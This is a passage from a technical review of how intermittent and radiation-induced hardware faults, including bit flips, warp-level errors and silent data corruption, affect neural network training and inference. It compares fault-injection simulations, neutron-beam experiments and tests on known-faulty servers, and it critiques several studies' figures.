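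Each run had only one burst, so the study tested the effect of duration but not recurrence. Wei and colleagues argue that an intermittent fault is unlikely to return while the same program is still running. This is reasonable for programs of at most 240,000 instructions, which a modern processor finishes in well under a millisecond, but a training run can last for months. They also left out the floating-point unit, because whether a small numerical error is a failure depends on the application. Neural networks do most of their computation in floating-point circuits, so the study's percentages don't apply to them.

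Gracia-Morán, Baraza Calvo and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of intermittent faults on the reliability of a Reduced Instruction Set*, tested repetition, but only within a burst. They simulated a small processor sorting a list and activated each fault between one and ten times at the same place. On the wires between the processor's parts, the share of single faults that led to a wrong result rose with the number of activations and levelled off at about 39%. If every activation were an independent chance of failure, the share would keep rising towards 100%. It probably levels off because faults on wires that the program hardly uses stay harmless however often they recur.

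In memory cells, transient faults did more harm than intermittent ones. The program rarely overwrote cells flipped by a transient fault, so they stayed wrong, whereas the intermittent faults ended with the burst.

In *Characterizing the Impact of Intermittent Hardware Faults on Programs*, Rashid, Pattabiraman and Gopalakrishnan injected 3,000 faults into each of eleven larger programs. Of the faults that the programs encountered, 53% caused a crash, 14% silently corrupted data and 33% had no effect. In one program, the crash rate rose from 34% for faults of 50 cycles to about 60% for faults of 50,000 cycles, and longer faults behaved much like permanent ones. The longest simulated faults lasted a million cycles, or a millisecond at one gigahertz. Rashid and colleagues could not practically simulate faults that return after hours or days, and they found no data on how long real faults stay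 active.

In these experiments, most intermittent faults that did any harm crashed the program, and half of those crashes happened within 100 instructions. An operator would notice a crash, but a fault confined to a neural network's arithmetic rarely produces an invalid address, so the program is more likely to continue with a wrong number.

### A recurring fault in training

Altenbernd and colleagues trained language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU. Their tool flipped a bit in one input to a chosen matrix-multiplication instruction just before the instruction ran. It restored the bit just afterwards, so only the result of that calculation was wrong.

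The first experiment tested each bit in turn, with faults in one training step out of ten. Flips in the sign and the mantissa had no measurable effect on the loss. Neither did flips in the three lowest exponent bits, which can multiply a number by at most 16. Flips in the next two bits, with factors of 256 and 65,536, raised the loss, and flips in the top three led to NaN.

They then varied how often the fault occurred, using the smallest model, trained for 1,000 steps. They flipped the second-highest exponent bit in one matrix-multiplication routine of the backward pass. (The paper calls this routine FP9, but the forward pass has only five routines, so this is evidently a slip for BP9.) Without faults, the final loss was 4.30 and varied by about 0.006 between ten runs with different starting weights.

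| Steps with a fault | Expected faulty steps in the run | Final loss | Increase per faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,000 | 7.38 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 4.77 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 4.33 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 4.30 | Too small to measure |

At a loss of 4.30, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 74 equally likely tokens. This number is the perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 7.38, it is about 1,600.

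Across the table, the damage is roughly proportional to the number of faulty steps. Going from a fault at every step to one in ten cut the number of faults tenfold and the damage less than sevenfold. These figures don't show that the model can recover between faults at lower rates, which Altenbernd and colleagues conclude and which may still be true. The result for one step in a thousand doesn't establish a safe rate either, because such a run contains about one fault, and an increase of 0.003 to 0.005 would be indistinguishable from normal variation. A run of 100,000 steps at the same rate would contain about a hundred faults.

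Another test started a fault at step 500 and kept it active for several steps in a row:

| Consecutive faulty steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 4.30 | 4.31 | 4.32 | 4.33 | 4.35 |

Nine faulty steps in a row raised the loss by 0.05, and about ten scattered ones raised it by 0.03. The difference is hardly larger than the variation between runs. For bursts this short, it seems to matter little whether the faults are consecutive or scattered.

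### What gradient clipping does

Training programs commonly limit the size of the gradients. They compute the norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared gradients. If it exceeds a threshold, they shrink every gradient by the same factor:

clipped gradient = gradient × threshold ÷ norm

Altenbernd and colleagues used a threshold of 1. The norm was usually about 2, but faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10^19.

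Clipping helps because of how the optimizer, the part of the program that changes the weights, remembers past gradients. The study used AdamW, a common optimizer that keeps two running averages for each weight. Leaving out some small terms, they are

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × gradient

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × gradient²

and the weight changes by the learning rate times m ÷ √v. A single gradient that dwarfs all the others gives m ÷ √v = 0.1 ÷ √0.001, or about 3.2, however large it is. The weight therefore moves by only about three learning rates in that step. The effect lasts longer than one step, however. m keeps pushing the weight the same way for a few dozen steps, and √v takes about 1,400 steps to fall by half, during which the weight changes more slowly than it should.

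This protection fails if the square of the gradient is too large for the number format. Then v becomes infinite and m ÷ √v becomes zero. Because 0.999 times infinity is still infinity, v stays infinite and the weight never changes again. In one of the runs without clipping, a corrupted gradient caused this and training stopped making progress. With clipping, the same fault caused repeated jumps in the loss, but training continued.

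Clipping can also waste a training step. If one wrong gradient raises the norm to 10^19, the program divides all the correct gradients by 10^19 as well, so the model learns practically nothing from that step. If the norm is infinite, the factor is 1 ÷ ∞ = 0 and all the gradients become zero. This can happen while every gradient is still finite, because the squares overflow first. The optimizer then updates the weights using only its old averages. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that with many GPUs, one faulty device could waste the work of all the others in that step. They didn't test this, but it follows from the formula if the program computes the norm after combining the gradients. Losing one step matters little in a long run, but a marginal chip that caused such a loss at every step would stop the training.

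### Catching a bad update

Altenbernd and colleagues also propose a detector. It measures the typical size of the weight changes in each group of weights and takes the largest, R. It flags a step if

change in R > μ ÷ (α × √(rise in gradient norm))

where μ is the average change in R early in training and α sets the sensitivity. The detector also flags any step whose norm is infinite or NaN. The program then repeats the flagged step before it goes on.

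They tested this over 10,000 steps with a fault every 100 steps on average, each lasting one to five steps:

| Weights | Final loss without faults | With faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, the models finished 3,000 to 4,000 steps of progress behind a fault-free run, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The detector slowed training by about 1%.

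Recovery was complete partly because the researchers switched fault injection off while repeating a step. On a real marginal chip, the condition that activates the fault may still hold a second later, so the repeat may go wrong too. The test also used only the two routines and the two bits that did the clearest damage without producing NaN.

Xia and colleagues later compared the detector with their own method, TrainSDC, on two models with 0.6 billion and about 1 billion weights. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down, but with the detector the final loss was only 0.004 to 0.005 too high. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, the detector removed less than 40% of the damage and left the loss 0.011 to 0.014 too high. The detector also slowed training by 11% to 12%. Although Xia and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and used their own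 version of it, the pattern is plausible, since small errors may not change the size of the updates enough to trigger an alarm.

### Damage that fades and damage that stays

A fault that makes the loss spike doesn't necessarily produce the worst final model. To separate the two effects, Xia and colleagues compared each faulty run with a fault-free run from the same starting point. They recorded the largest difference in loss at any step and the difference at the end.

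They used two language models with 124 and 135 million weights. In one step out of a hundred, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 of the numbers output by one part of one layer. They call these faults transient, but the pattern is closer to that of an intermittent fault, because a particle is unlikely to strike the same part of the same layer about eight times in 800 steps.

The effect of the faults depended on which part of attention they hit. In attention, a language model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It scores a token's query against the keys of the other tokens, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average the values. Faults in the values caused large jumps in the loss, which later steps mostly undid. Faults in the queries and keys caused only small jumps but left some of the largest gaps at the end of training.

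These faults are hard to see because of the averaging. A wrong query, however large, can only change each value's share of the average. The result is still an average of correct values, so no enormous number reaches the next layer. But the model still attends to the wrong tokens, and its weights adapt to that. A corrupted value goes straight into the average and is easy to spot in later layers.

The same pattern appeared in a different layer, and also when faults hit only one step in a thousand, or about one step in the whole run. Faults in the backward pass did lasting damage almost wherever they occurred.

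Xia and colleagues attribute much of the damage from faults in the backward pass to gradients being small. A gradient of 2^−20 is stored with the exponent 107, or 01101011 in binary. The bit worth 16 is 0, and flipping it to 1 makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. If the program multiplies the loss by 2^15 before computing gradients, the same gradient becomes 2^−5, which is stored with the exponent 122, or 01111010. The bit worth 16 is now 1, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does little harm. The program divides all the gradients by 2^15 before using them, so the scaling doesn't otherwise affect training. The highest exponent bit is 0 in both cases, so flipping it is still dangerous.

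### Error patterns from a simulated chip

In their study of language model training, Tyagi and colleagues worked harder than the others to make the errors realistic. They simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, recorded more than 6,000 resulting error patterns, and replayed those that the chip's own checks would have missed. They did this in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of them faulty.

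Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the number format and model, ended within 1% of the normal perplexity of 28.54. Training with a fault in at most one step in a hundred showed no difference from fault-free training, but damage appeared when faults occurred in one step in twenty or more. When a float16 (16-bit floating point) model had the fault active at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, which is practically normal, but the worst 5% of runs ended at 192 or more.

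In some runs, the loss occasionally became NaN, the program skipped those steps, and training recovered. With more frequent faults, it skipped so many steps that training failed. Other runs never produced a NaN but settled at a higher loss. In others, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted steadily away from those of the fault-free run. Models from this last group, and even some from the runs that recovered, did worse on two language tests, although someone checking only the loss would have accepted them.

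Two of the study's conclusions seem weaker. One is that faults do more harm early in training. In the experiment, a fault that started earlier also stayed in the system longer, so the extra damage may simply come from more faulty steps. The other is that 8-bit floating point is the most resilient format and float16 the least. That ranking mainly describes runs that finished. If crashes count as well, the order for the smaller model is reversed:

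| Format | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11.0% | 16.7% | 27.7% |
| bfloat16 | 6.3% | 26.9% | 33.2% |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.5% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

The better format depends on whether the operator is more worried about crashes, which waste time, or about bad models that nobody notices, which may do more harm. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the crashes to the narrower range of the lower-precision formats, but this can't be right for bfloat16, which has a far wider range than float16.

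### Are faults in the forward pass harmless?

Altenbernd and colleagues found that the forward pass was largely robust. Apart from flips in the top exponent bit, which produced NaN almost everywhere, nearly all the measurable damage to the final loss came from the backward pass. Xia and colleagues found lasting damage from the forward pass too, and Tyagi and colleagues counted it among the most vulnerable places. The three experiments differed in several ways:

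| | Altenbernd and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Tyagi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the models compared | 60 million | 124 and 135 million | 124 and 355 million |
| Size of a fault | One bit in the inputs to one small part of the GPU | Four bits in each of 100,000 numbers | Patterns from simulated defects |
| Share of faulty steps | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | From 1 in 1,000 to all |
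| Smallest change in loss that counted | About 0.006 | About 0.0005 | About 0.01 |

How many numbers each fault corrupted probably explains most of the conflict. Four random flips in a 16-bit number include the top exponent bit a quarter of the time, so each fault in the study by Xia and colleagues could create about 25,000 enormous numbers at once. When Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted the calculation that compares queries with keys, some scores rose as high as 3 × 10^20, but their faults disturbed far fewer numbers, and the final loss hardly changed.

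The studies also differed in precision. Xia and colleagues continued all their runs from the same saved model, and repeated fault-free runs ended within 0.0005 of each other, so they could detect damage about a tenth the size of what Altenbernd and colleagues would have treated as normal variation. Altenbernd and colleagues noticed that the weights changed in every faulty run, including those with faults in the forward pass. They found no damage above 0.006 in 1,000 steps, but smaller or later damage remains possible.

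A further test by Xia and colleagues suggests that the two studies agree when faults are small. In runs where each fault corrupted ten numbers, about half of the faults hit the forward pass. Multiplying the loss by 2^15, which protects only the backward pass, removed 95% to 98% of the lasting damage, so the unprotected forward faults can have caused only a few per cent of it. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, the run with scaling alone hit infinite values until the researchers added checks on the forward pass.

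The model sizes are too similar to explain much. The number of GPUs may matter more for the results of Tyagi and colleagues, which don't fit a simple division between forward-pass and backward-pass errors. The backward pass computes gradients for each layer's weights and for its inputs, and it passes the input gradients to the preceding layer. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, even though these gradients directly update the weights, while errors in the input gradients were about as harmful as errors in the forward pass.

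Tyagi and colleagues say that a wrong weight gradient does less harm because the optimizer's running averages smooth it out and averaging over the 16 GPUs dilutes it. But the same averaging applies to errors in the forward pass or in input gradients, since these also end up in the faulty GPU's weight gradients. A likelier reason is that these other errors spread. A wrong input gradient, for example, passes through all the earlier layers and can corrupt the gradients of each, while a wrong weight gradient affects one layer.

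Altenbernd and colleagues didn't report their backward-pass results separately for the two kinds of gradient, so their data can't settle this. Together, the studies suggest that the backward pass is more sensitive to small faults, but they don't justify leaving the forward pass unprotected.

### How far the simulations are from a real cluster

The largest of these models has 1.3 billion weights, and most of the detailed results come from models a tenth that size or smaller. Altenbernd and colleagues measured loss increases of 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08 at their three model sizes. These show no clear trend, and the mix of flipped bits differed for the largest model. They also used a single GPU, so they could not measure how much averaging over thousands of devices would dilute an error, or how often one device would corrupt a training step for all of them.

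The simulated fault rates are much higher than those in practice. Altenbernd and colleagues describe theirs as stress tests, higher than any rate that large training projects have reported. If each step takes ten seconds, a fault in one of every hundred steps means a fault about every 17 minutes. One can't simply scale the damage down to a realistic rate, because the effect of a single fault was too small to measure.

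The researchers also had to assume the timing of the faults. Tyagi and colleagues based their range of activation rates on general statements in earlier reliability reports, and their model leaves out bursts. Experiments on machines known to be faulty avoid this problem but give researchers much less control.

The choice to flip a bit, rather than hold it at 0 or 1, also affects the result, as it did in the ordinary programs. An exponent bit stuck at 0 can only make a number smaller, and if it is the top exponent bit, numbers below 2 don't change. The top exponent bit stuck at 1 turns nearly every affected number into an enormous one or NaN. Simulating both defects with the same flip therefore greatly exaggerates the harm from a bit stuck at 0.

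## Neutron beam experiments compared with simulation

In every simulation described so far, the results depended on the kind of fault the researchers chose to inject. In a beam experiment, neutrons hit a chip while it runs a network, and the researchers don't choose the faults that result. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) used both methods on the same network in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*. They found that simulations using single-bit flips, the usual choice, greatly underestimate how often an error changes the network's decision.

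### From beam hours to a failure rate

They used two beams, ChipIR in England and LANSCE at Los Alamos in the United States, whose neutrons have a spread of energies similar to that in the atmosphere. The chip runs the same network over and over, and a program compares each output with a fault-free one. If the network stops responding, software restarts it. If the whole computer stops responding, a remote switch turns it off and on again. The failure rate is then

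FIT = (errors ÷ neutrons per cm²) × 13 × 10^9

where 13 is the natural flux at sea level, in neutrons per square centimetre per hour. Suppose a chip makes 100 errors in 24 hours at 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. It has received about 3 × 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre, so its rate is 4.3 FIT.

This scaling assumes that each error comes from a single strike, as it would in nature. The researchers therefore kept errors below one in 1,000 runs. A hundred errors give the total rate to within about 20%, but if only five of them are critical, the true critical rate could be anywhere from a third of the measured rate to more than twice as high.

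The published fluxes give an acceleration of

3,500,000 × 3,600 ÷ 13 ≈ 970 million

so one hour in the beam equals about 110,000 years of natural exposure. This doesn't match the paper's own figure of "more than 380,000 years", which would take only 3.4 hours. Each network spent at least 24 hours in the beam, or about 2.7 million years. The authors may have rounded the acceleration down to 100 million, since they describe it as about eight orders of magnitude. The figure would then correspond to 33 hours, which is still too few for four networks. The mistake doesn't affect the failure rates, because those come from the neutron count.

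*Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar error. It uses the same flux and correctly equates 60 seconds with 1,844 years, but it equates 266 hours with "258 billion years" instead of 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years. *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing*, an article by ISIS Neutron and Muon Source, which runs ChipIR, repeats the incorrect figure.

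Fernandes dos Santos and his co-authors publish only relative failure rates, because the absolute ones are commercially sensitive. However, *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) quotes an absolute rate from earlier work of about one error every three to four years for a modern GPU. This seems far too high, because at the beam flux above it would mean about nine errors a second, and each run would have to finish in about a tenth of a millisecond to keep errors below one in 1,000 runs.

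### Errors that change the decision

The 2022 study tested two Nvidia GPUs. The older K40 ran the object detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN and the image classifier ResNet. The V100 ran YOLOv3 in float16 and float32. The beam was narrow enough to miss the K40's main memory. The V100's memory is too close to the processor for that, so the researchers tested the V100 only with ECC switched on.

Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. The share of silent errors that changed what the network detected varied widely:

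| Network | GPU | Critical share, ECC off | Critical share, ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | K40 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | K40 | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3, float16 | V100 | Not tested | 21% |
| YOLOv3, float32 | V100 | Not tested | 27% |

The 61% is a share of the silent errors that remain with ECC on, and it is high mainly because ECC removes so many harmless errors. ECC cut silent errors about tenfold in plain matrix multiplication, but less in the networks. The two versions of the paper differ on how much less. The long version gives the three K40 networks' error rates with ECC as 21%, 13.6% and 22% "less than" without it, while the conference version, *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (2022), gives them as 21%, 13.6% and 22% *of* the rates without it.

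The conference version is almost certainly right. If ECC had removed only 21% of YOLOv1's silent errors while the critical share rose from 8% to 61%, it would have made critical errors six times as common. With the conference version's figures, 100 silent errors without ECC become:

| | Tolerable, ECC off | Tolerable, ECC on | Critical, ECC off | Critical, ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 92 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
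| Faster R-CNN | 95 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

ECC removed about nine in ten of the tolerable errors but left critical errors roughly as common as before. The increase from 8 to 13 is probably due to chance. Most critical errors must therefore start somewhere that ECC doesn't protect.

### One strike, many wrong numbers

A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps. All the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction on different data, and a shared circuit called the scheduler controls when they do so. If a neutron upsets the scheduler, all 32 threads can produce wrong results at once.

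Matrix multiplication makes up 70% to 86% of the operations in these networks. The GPU divides the output matrix into tiles and gives each tile to one of its processing blocks. If a fault sends a thread to the wrong block, or some threads fail to wait for the others, much of a tile can be wrong. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues sorted the corrupted matrices by whether they had a single wrong number or several in a line, in a rectangle or scattered at random. Most had more than one wrong number, even though a single neutron caused each corruption.

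They consider block errors potentially the worst for a network. This is plausible because the next layer usually combines neighbouring values, and correct neighbours can outweigh one wrong value more easily than a whole block of them. ECC repairs many of the faults that cause single and line errors, so block errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* supports this account with a different method. Its simulation of a GPU's logic gates took more than three million simulator hours, and the wrong results formed regular patterns aligned with the warps. By contrast, a simulated bit flip in the output of one instruction always left exactly one wrong number in the result of a matrix multiplication. Flipping more bits doesn't necessarily reproduce the warp-aligned patterns. For example, Chai and colleagues flipped multiple random bits in language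 models, but the flips were scattered rather than grouped by warp.

### Richer simulated faults

To imitate the beam, Fernandes dos Santos and his co-authors modified NVBitFI, an Nvidia tool that changes the results of individual instructions while a program runs on a GPU. They injected four kinds of fault into YOLOv3:

- one flipped bit in one result
- a random value in place of one result
- random values in place of a result in every thread of a warp
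- zeros in place of a result in every thread of a warp

In float32, the critical share was 39% for a single random value and 50% for a warp of random values. A warp of zeros changed the output only 4% of the time, and a single flipped bit did so 2.9% of the time, so the size of the wrong values matters as well as their number.

For all four kinds together, the critical share was 8.66 times that for single-bit flips in float32 and 3.53 times in float16. Calculated from the published percentages, this is about 27% in float32 and 24% in float16. In the beam experiments, the shares were 27% and 21%, respectively.

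The factor of 8.66 compares two simulations. It approximates the gap between simulation and beam only because the mixed simulation came so close to the beam results. It also describes the share of errors that are critical, not how often errors occur. Using the critical share from single-bit flips in the product formula for critical errors would give a result almost nine times too low for this network in float32. The raw fault rate would still have to come from another source.

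The close match is the best evidence that simulation is useful. Simulating single-bit flips gave a misleading answer because the faults were unrealistic. A simulation with more realistic faults can still do things a beam can't, such as putting a fault in a chosen layer. Simulating the whole circuit would be more accurate, but Fernandes dos Santos and his co-authors estimate that it would take 480,000 hours, or 55 years, for one configuration of matrix multiplication. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for accelerators, where accurate analysis needs a detailed hardware model that is much slower than injecting faults in software. Taking error patterns from a small circuit simulation and injecting them in software is a sensible compromise.

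Still, the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers injected 2,000 faults of each kind, but there is no reason to think neutrons cause the four kinds equally often. With other proportions, the critical share in float32 could have been anywhere from about 3% to 50%. They also ran the simulation only on images for which the beam had already caused critical errors, and the network may be easier to disturb on those images. A better test would use the simulation to predict a result that hadn't yet been measured in the beam.

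### Predicting the effect of protection

A later study by Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, comes close to such a test. It introduces DieHardNet, a version of ResNet designed to withstand faults. The network filters out NaN values and limits activations to at most 6, applying the limit before normalisation so that a huge value can't distort later steps. The researchers also injected faults during training. Injecting single wrong values made no difference to reliability, while injecting blocks of wrong values worked as well as injecting a mixture of all the patterns.

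They then compared DieHardNet with the ordinary network, first by injecting a mixture of single-thread and whole-warp faults and then in the beam:

| Test | Reduction in critical errors |
|---|---|
| Simulation, 10 image classes | 106-fold |
| Simulation, 100 image classes | 5.9-fold |
| Beam, Pascal GPU without ECC | 3.5-fold |
| Beam, Ampere GPU without ECC | 1.2-fold |
| Beam, Ampere GPU with ECC | 2.7-fold |

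The 106-fold reduction is based on only about two critical errors in 2,000 injections with DieHardNet, compared with 213 with the ordinary network. Even allowing for chance, the simulated reduction is at least about thirtyfold, far more than in any of the beam tests. The simulated reduction for 100 classes is closer to the beam results but still too large. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a reduction of up to 100 times.

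A table in the paper lists DieHardNet as preventing 93.22% of critical errors in the beam. According to the text, however, DieHardNet's critical errors were 93.22% rarer than its own tolerable errors. They were 63% rarer than the ordinary network's critical errors on the same GPU.

The injected faults probably overstated the protection's benefit because they changed only the results of floating-point instructions, and the researchers had trained DieHardNet on similar errors. A neutron can also hit a cache, a scheduler or a circuit that calculates addresses. Limiting activations to 6 doesn't help if the GPU reads numbers within that limit from the wrong address.

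For the ordinary network, the mixture instead overestimated the critical share. In simulation, 23% of silent errors were critical with 10 classes and 19% with 100. The beam results imply about 6.5% on the Pascal GPU and 12% on the Ampere GPU with ECC. Without ECC, many errors presumably come from small flips in memory, which the mixture underrepresents. The right mixture therefore seems to depend on the chip and its protection, so one that worked for the V100 may not work elsewhere.

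ECC also made crashes of the ordinary network 3.1 times as frequent on the Ampere GPU. With ECC on, nearly three-quarters of crashes happened because the hardware had detected a double-bit error and stopped the program. For many users ECC is still worth using, because a crash, unlike a silent error, is visible.

### Transformers and newer accelerators

*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* (Roquet, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 vision transformers on two generations of Nvidia GPU, using over 70 hours of neutron beam and 600 hours of simulation. Vision transformers process images using attention, as language models do with text. According to *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026), the study found that ECC reduced silent errors without eliminating them,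 and that strikes on shared memory or the warp scheduler could spread infinite, undefined or very large values. The mechanism behind the gap therefore persists in transformers, but these findings don't establish that the gap is still as large as 8.66.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues simulated only random bit flips in stored weights. They found that keeping three copies of the top exponent bit protected the networks better than ECC, and suggest that the method could replace ECC in many systems. That may be true for errors in stored weights, but the method wouldn't stop a scheduler fault from corrupting a tile of correctly stored numbers.

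The results look milder on Google's Coral Edge TPU, a small accelerator that computes with 8-bit integers. Coelho and colleagues tested six vision transformers on it and found few critical errors. Even when the top answer was wrong, the right one was among the top five. The number format probably helps, because an 8-bit activation can't become extremely large. But the study included no simulation of single-bit flips for comparison, so we can't tell whether the gap between beam and simulation results is smaller on this chip.

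Larger models didn't always have higher rates of silent errors. Of two standard transformers, the larger had 5.3 times the rate of the smaller. It had twice as many attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), and each was twice as large. Three models of another design had nearly equal rates, although the largest was 2.6 times the size of the smallest.

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a proton test of one of Google's data-centre TPUs. The beam covered both the processor and its memory stacks. Silent errors, mainly from the processor's logic and on-chip memory, occurred once per 14 to 20 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation). Memory errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct occurred once per 44 rad, and system crashes once per 5,000 rad. Silent errors outnumbered system crashes by at least 250 to 1, whereas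 crashes were more common than silent errors on the GPUs in the 2022 study.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the absolute rate of silent errors. At this beam's energy, a dose of one rad corresponds to about eight million protons per square centimetre. If a proton is about as likely as an atmospheric neutron to cause an error, the rate is roughly 100 FIT per chip at sea level, or one silent error about every six weeks in a cluster of 10,000 such chips. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but it is about 300 times lower than the rate Cavagnero and colleagues quote for GPUs.

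### Where faults start, and faults that no neutron causes

A neutron beam irradiates the whole processor, and researchers observe only the output. If an object-detection network misses a pedestrian, the neutron could have hit a register, an adder or the scheduler. Comparing runs with ECC on and off helps narrow down the location, since errors that disappear with ECC on probably came from protected memory.

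To trace errors further, Coelho and colleagues ran separate parts of a transformer in the beam, recorded the wrong outputs and fed them into the complete network. In the first step, which turns patches of the image into numbers, 15% to 20% of silent errors changed the final answer. Errors in the later layers were more frequent but rarely changed it. This method combines errors from real strikes with the control of a simulation, but it shows only which part of the network an error arose in, not which circuit.

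Beam experiments can't capture intermittent faults. The beam increases the rate of particle strikes by a factor of 970 million, but it doesn't speed up the corrosion of contacts or make heat cause a slow circuit to miss its deadline more often. In 24 hours, the chip receives 2.7 million years' worth of neutrons but ages by only about a day. Researchers also test only a few chips, so they would probably miss a defect that affects one in a thousand.

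Suppose the experimenters happened to test a marginal chip that miscalculates once a week, and the error occurred during their 24 hours of testing. They would count it with the other errors and divide the total by the number of neutrons. The error would then add only 0.04 FIT to their result, although the true rate of that fault is about six million FIT.

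## Experiments on machines known to be faulty

Researchers can study real intermittent faults by comparing a machine that has one with a sound machine doing the same work. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, using 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn from use because of silent data corruption.

### A healthy partner for each faulty machine

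Each server, or node, holds several accelerators. The provider tests a node after installing it and again whenever a customer returns it. The tests put the arithmetic and communication circuits under load and train a small language model whose correct results are known. All 15 nodes in the experiments had failed these tests. Some had passed at first and began to fail only after they had been used for training for some time.

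Ma and colleagues trained the same language model on a faulty node and a healthy one at the same time. Even two healthy nodes can produce slightly different results, because rounding depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. The team therefore used the XLA compiler, which keeps this order constant, and confirmed that 15 healthy nodes all gave identical results. Any difference within a pair then had to come from the faulty node.

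One wrong number soon makes many later ones wrong, so a difference at the end of training doesn't show where or how often errors arose. To separate the effects, the researchers overwrote the faulty node's values with the healthy node's at chosen points:

| What they overwrote | What they could then measure |
|---|---|
| The output of every attention and feed-forward block | Errors that arise within one block |
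| The weights, after every training step | Errors in the gradients of one step |
| Nothing | The accumulated effect on the model |

Each layer of a language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The model had the design of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, but in the block-by-block experiment it had half as many layers.

### How often and how badly the machines erred

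For each block, Ma and colleagues calculated

mismatch frequency = wrong numbers in the output ÷ all numbers in the output

mismatch severity = average of |wrong − right| ÷ |right| over the wrong numbers

A severity of 1 means the numbers are off by 100% on average, as when zeros replace the right values. The published frequencies are averages over the whole run, but the severities are the worst found in any layer at any moment. Severity also becomes huge when the right value is close to zero. If 0.001 replaces 0.000001, the severity is 999, although the difference may not matter. Such near-zero values probably explain much of the highest figure, about 10^13 on Node 9, since that node's gradients were never off by more than 1.7%.

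The nodes differed enormously. The table shows eight of them, with the gradient results from the second experiment:

| Node | Wrong numbers, attention in the forward pass | Highest severity there | Largest gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9% | 318 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1,120 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 16 per million | 99 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 4 per billion | 3 | 1.9% |
| 6 | 2 per billion | 1 | 0.4% |
| 14 | 0.06 per billion | 1.1 | 3.7% |
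| 15 | None | None | 0.04% |
| 2 | None | None | 0.2% |

Nodes 2, 3 and 12 had no mismatches in any block, forward or backward. Node 15 had a few in the backward pass. Its results for individual layers are all multiples of the same smallest value, which suggests that it produced five wrong numbers out of nearly 700 trillion in the entire run.

Errors came in spikes. Nodes 7 and 14 computed correctly most of the time, then suddenly produced many wrong numbers. Errors on nodes 10 and 11 were worst during the first few steps, probably because starting a training run loads the system heavily.

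The measurement also reduced the number of errors. Stopping after every block to compare values leaves the accelerators idle part of the time, and a marginal circuit is less likely to fail under lighter load. Node 14 rarely erred in this experiment, but when the researchers intervened only once per step, its gradients were wrong at every step. The block-by-block frequencies therefore probably underestimate how often errors occur in normal training.

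The gradient error in the table is the size of the difference between the two nodes' gradients, divided by the size of the correct gradient:

gradient error = ‖faulty gradient − correct gradient‖ ÷ ‖correct gradient‖

Even the largest error, 5.1%, would turn the gradient by only about three degrees. The frequency of wrong numbers was a poor predictor of this error. Node 10 had millions of times as many wrong numbers in attention's forward pass as Node 14, but its largest gradient error was less than a third of Node 14's. Nodes 2 and 12 had gradient errors of up to 0.2% without any block mismatch. Either the heavier load of the second experiment activated their faults, or the errors arose in a part of the model outside the blocks.

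### Drifting weights and two ruined models

When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate over 2,500 training steps, the loss curves of all 15 faulty nodes looked the same as the healthy node's, but the weights moved steadily away from the healthy node's weights. On Node 13, the weights stayed identical to the healthy node's until step 450, then began to diverge quickly.

On most nodes the weights diverged at similar speeds, even though the nodes had very different error frequencies. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only starts the divergence, and that the shape of the loss surface, meaning how the loss changes with the weights, drives it from there. This seems right, but it makes divergence a poor measure of harm, because a harmless rounding difference would probably start it too. They also say that the models converge to different optima. This experiment cannot show that, because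 it ran for only 2,500 steps of a schedule meant for 100,000, and 2,000 of those were warm-up, during which the learning rate is still rising.

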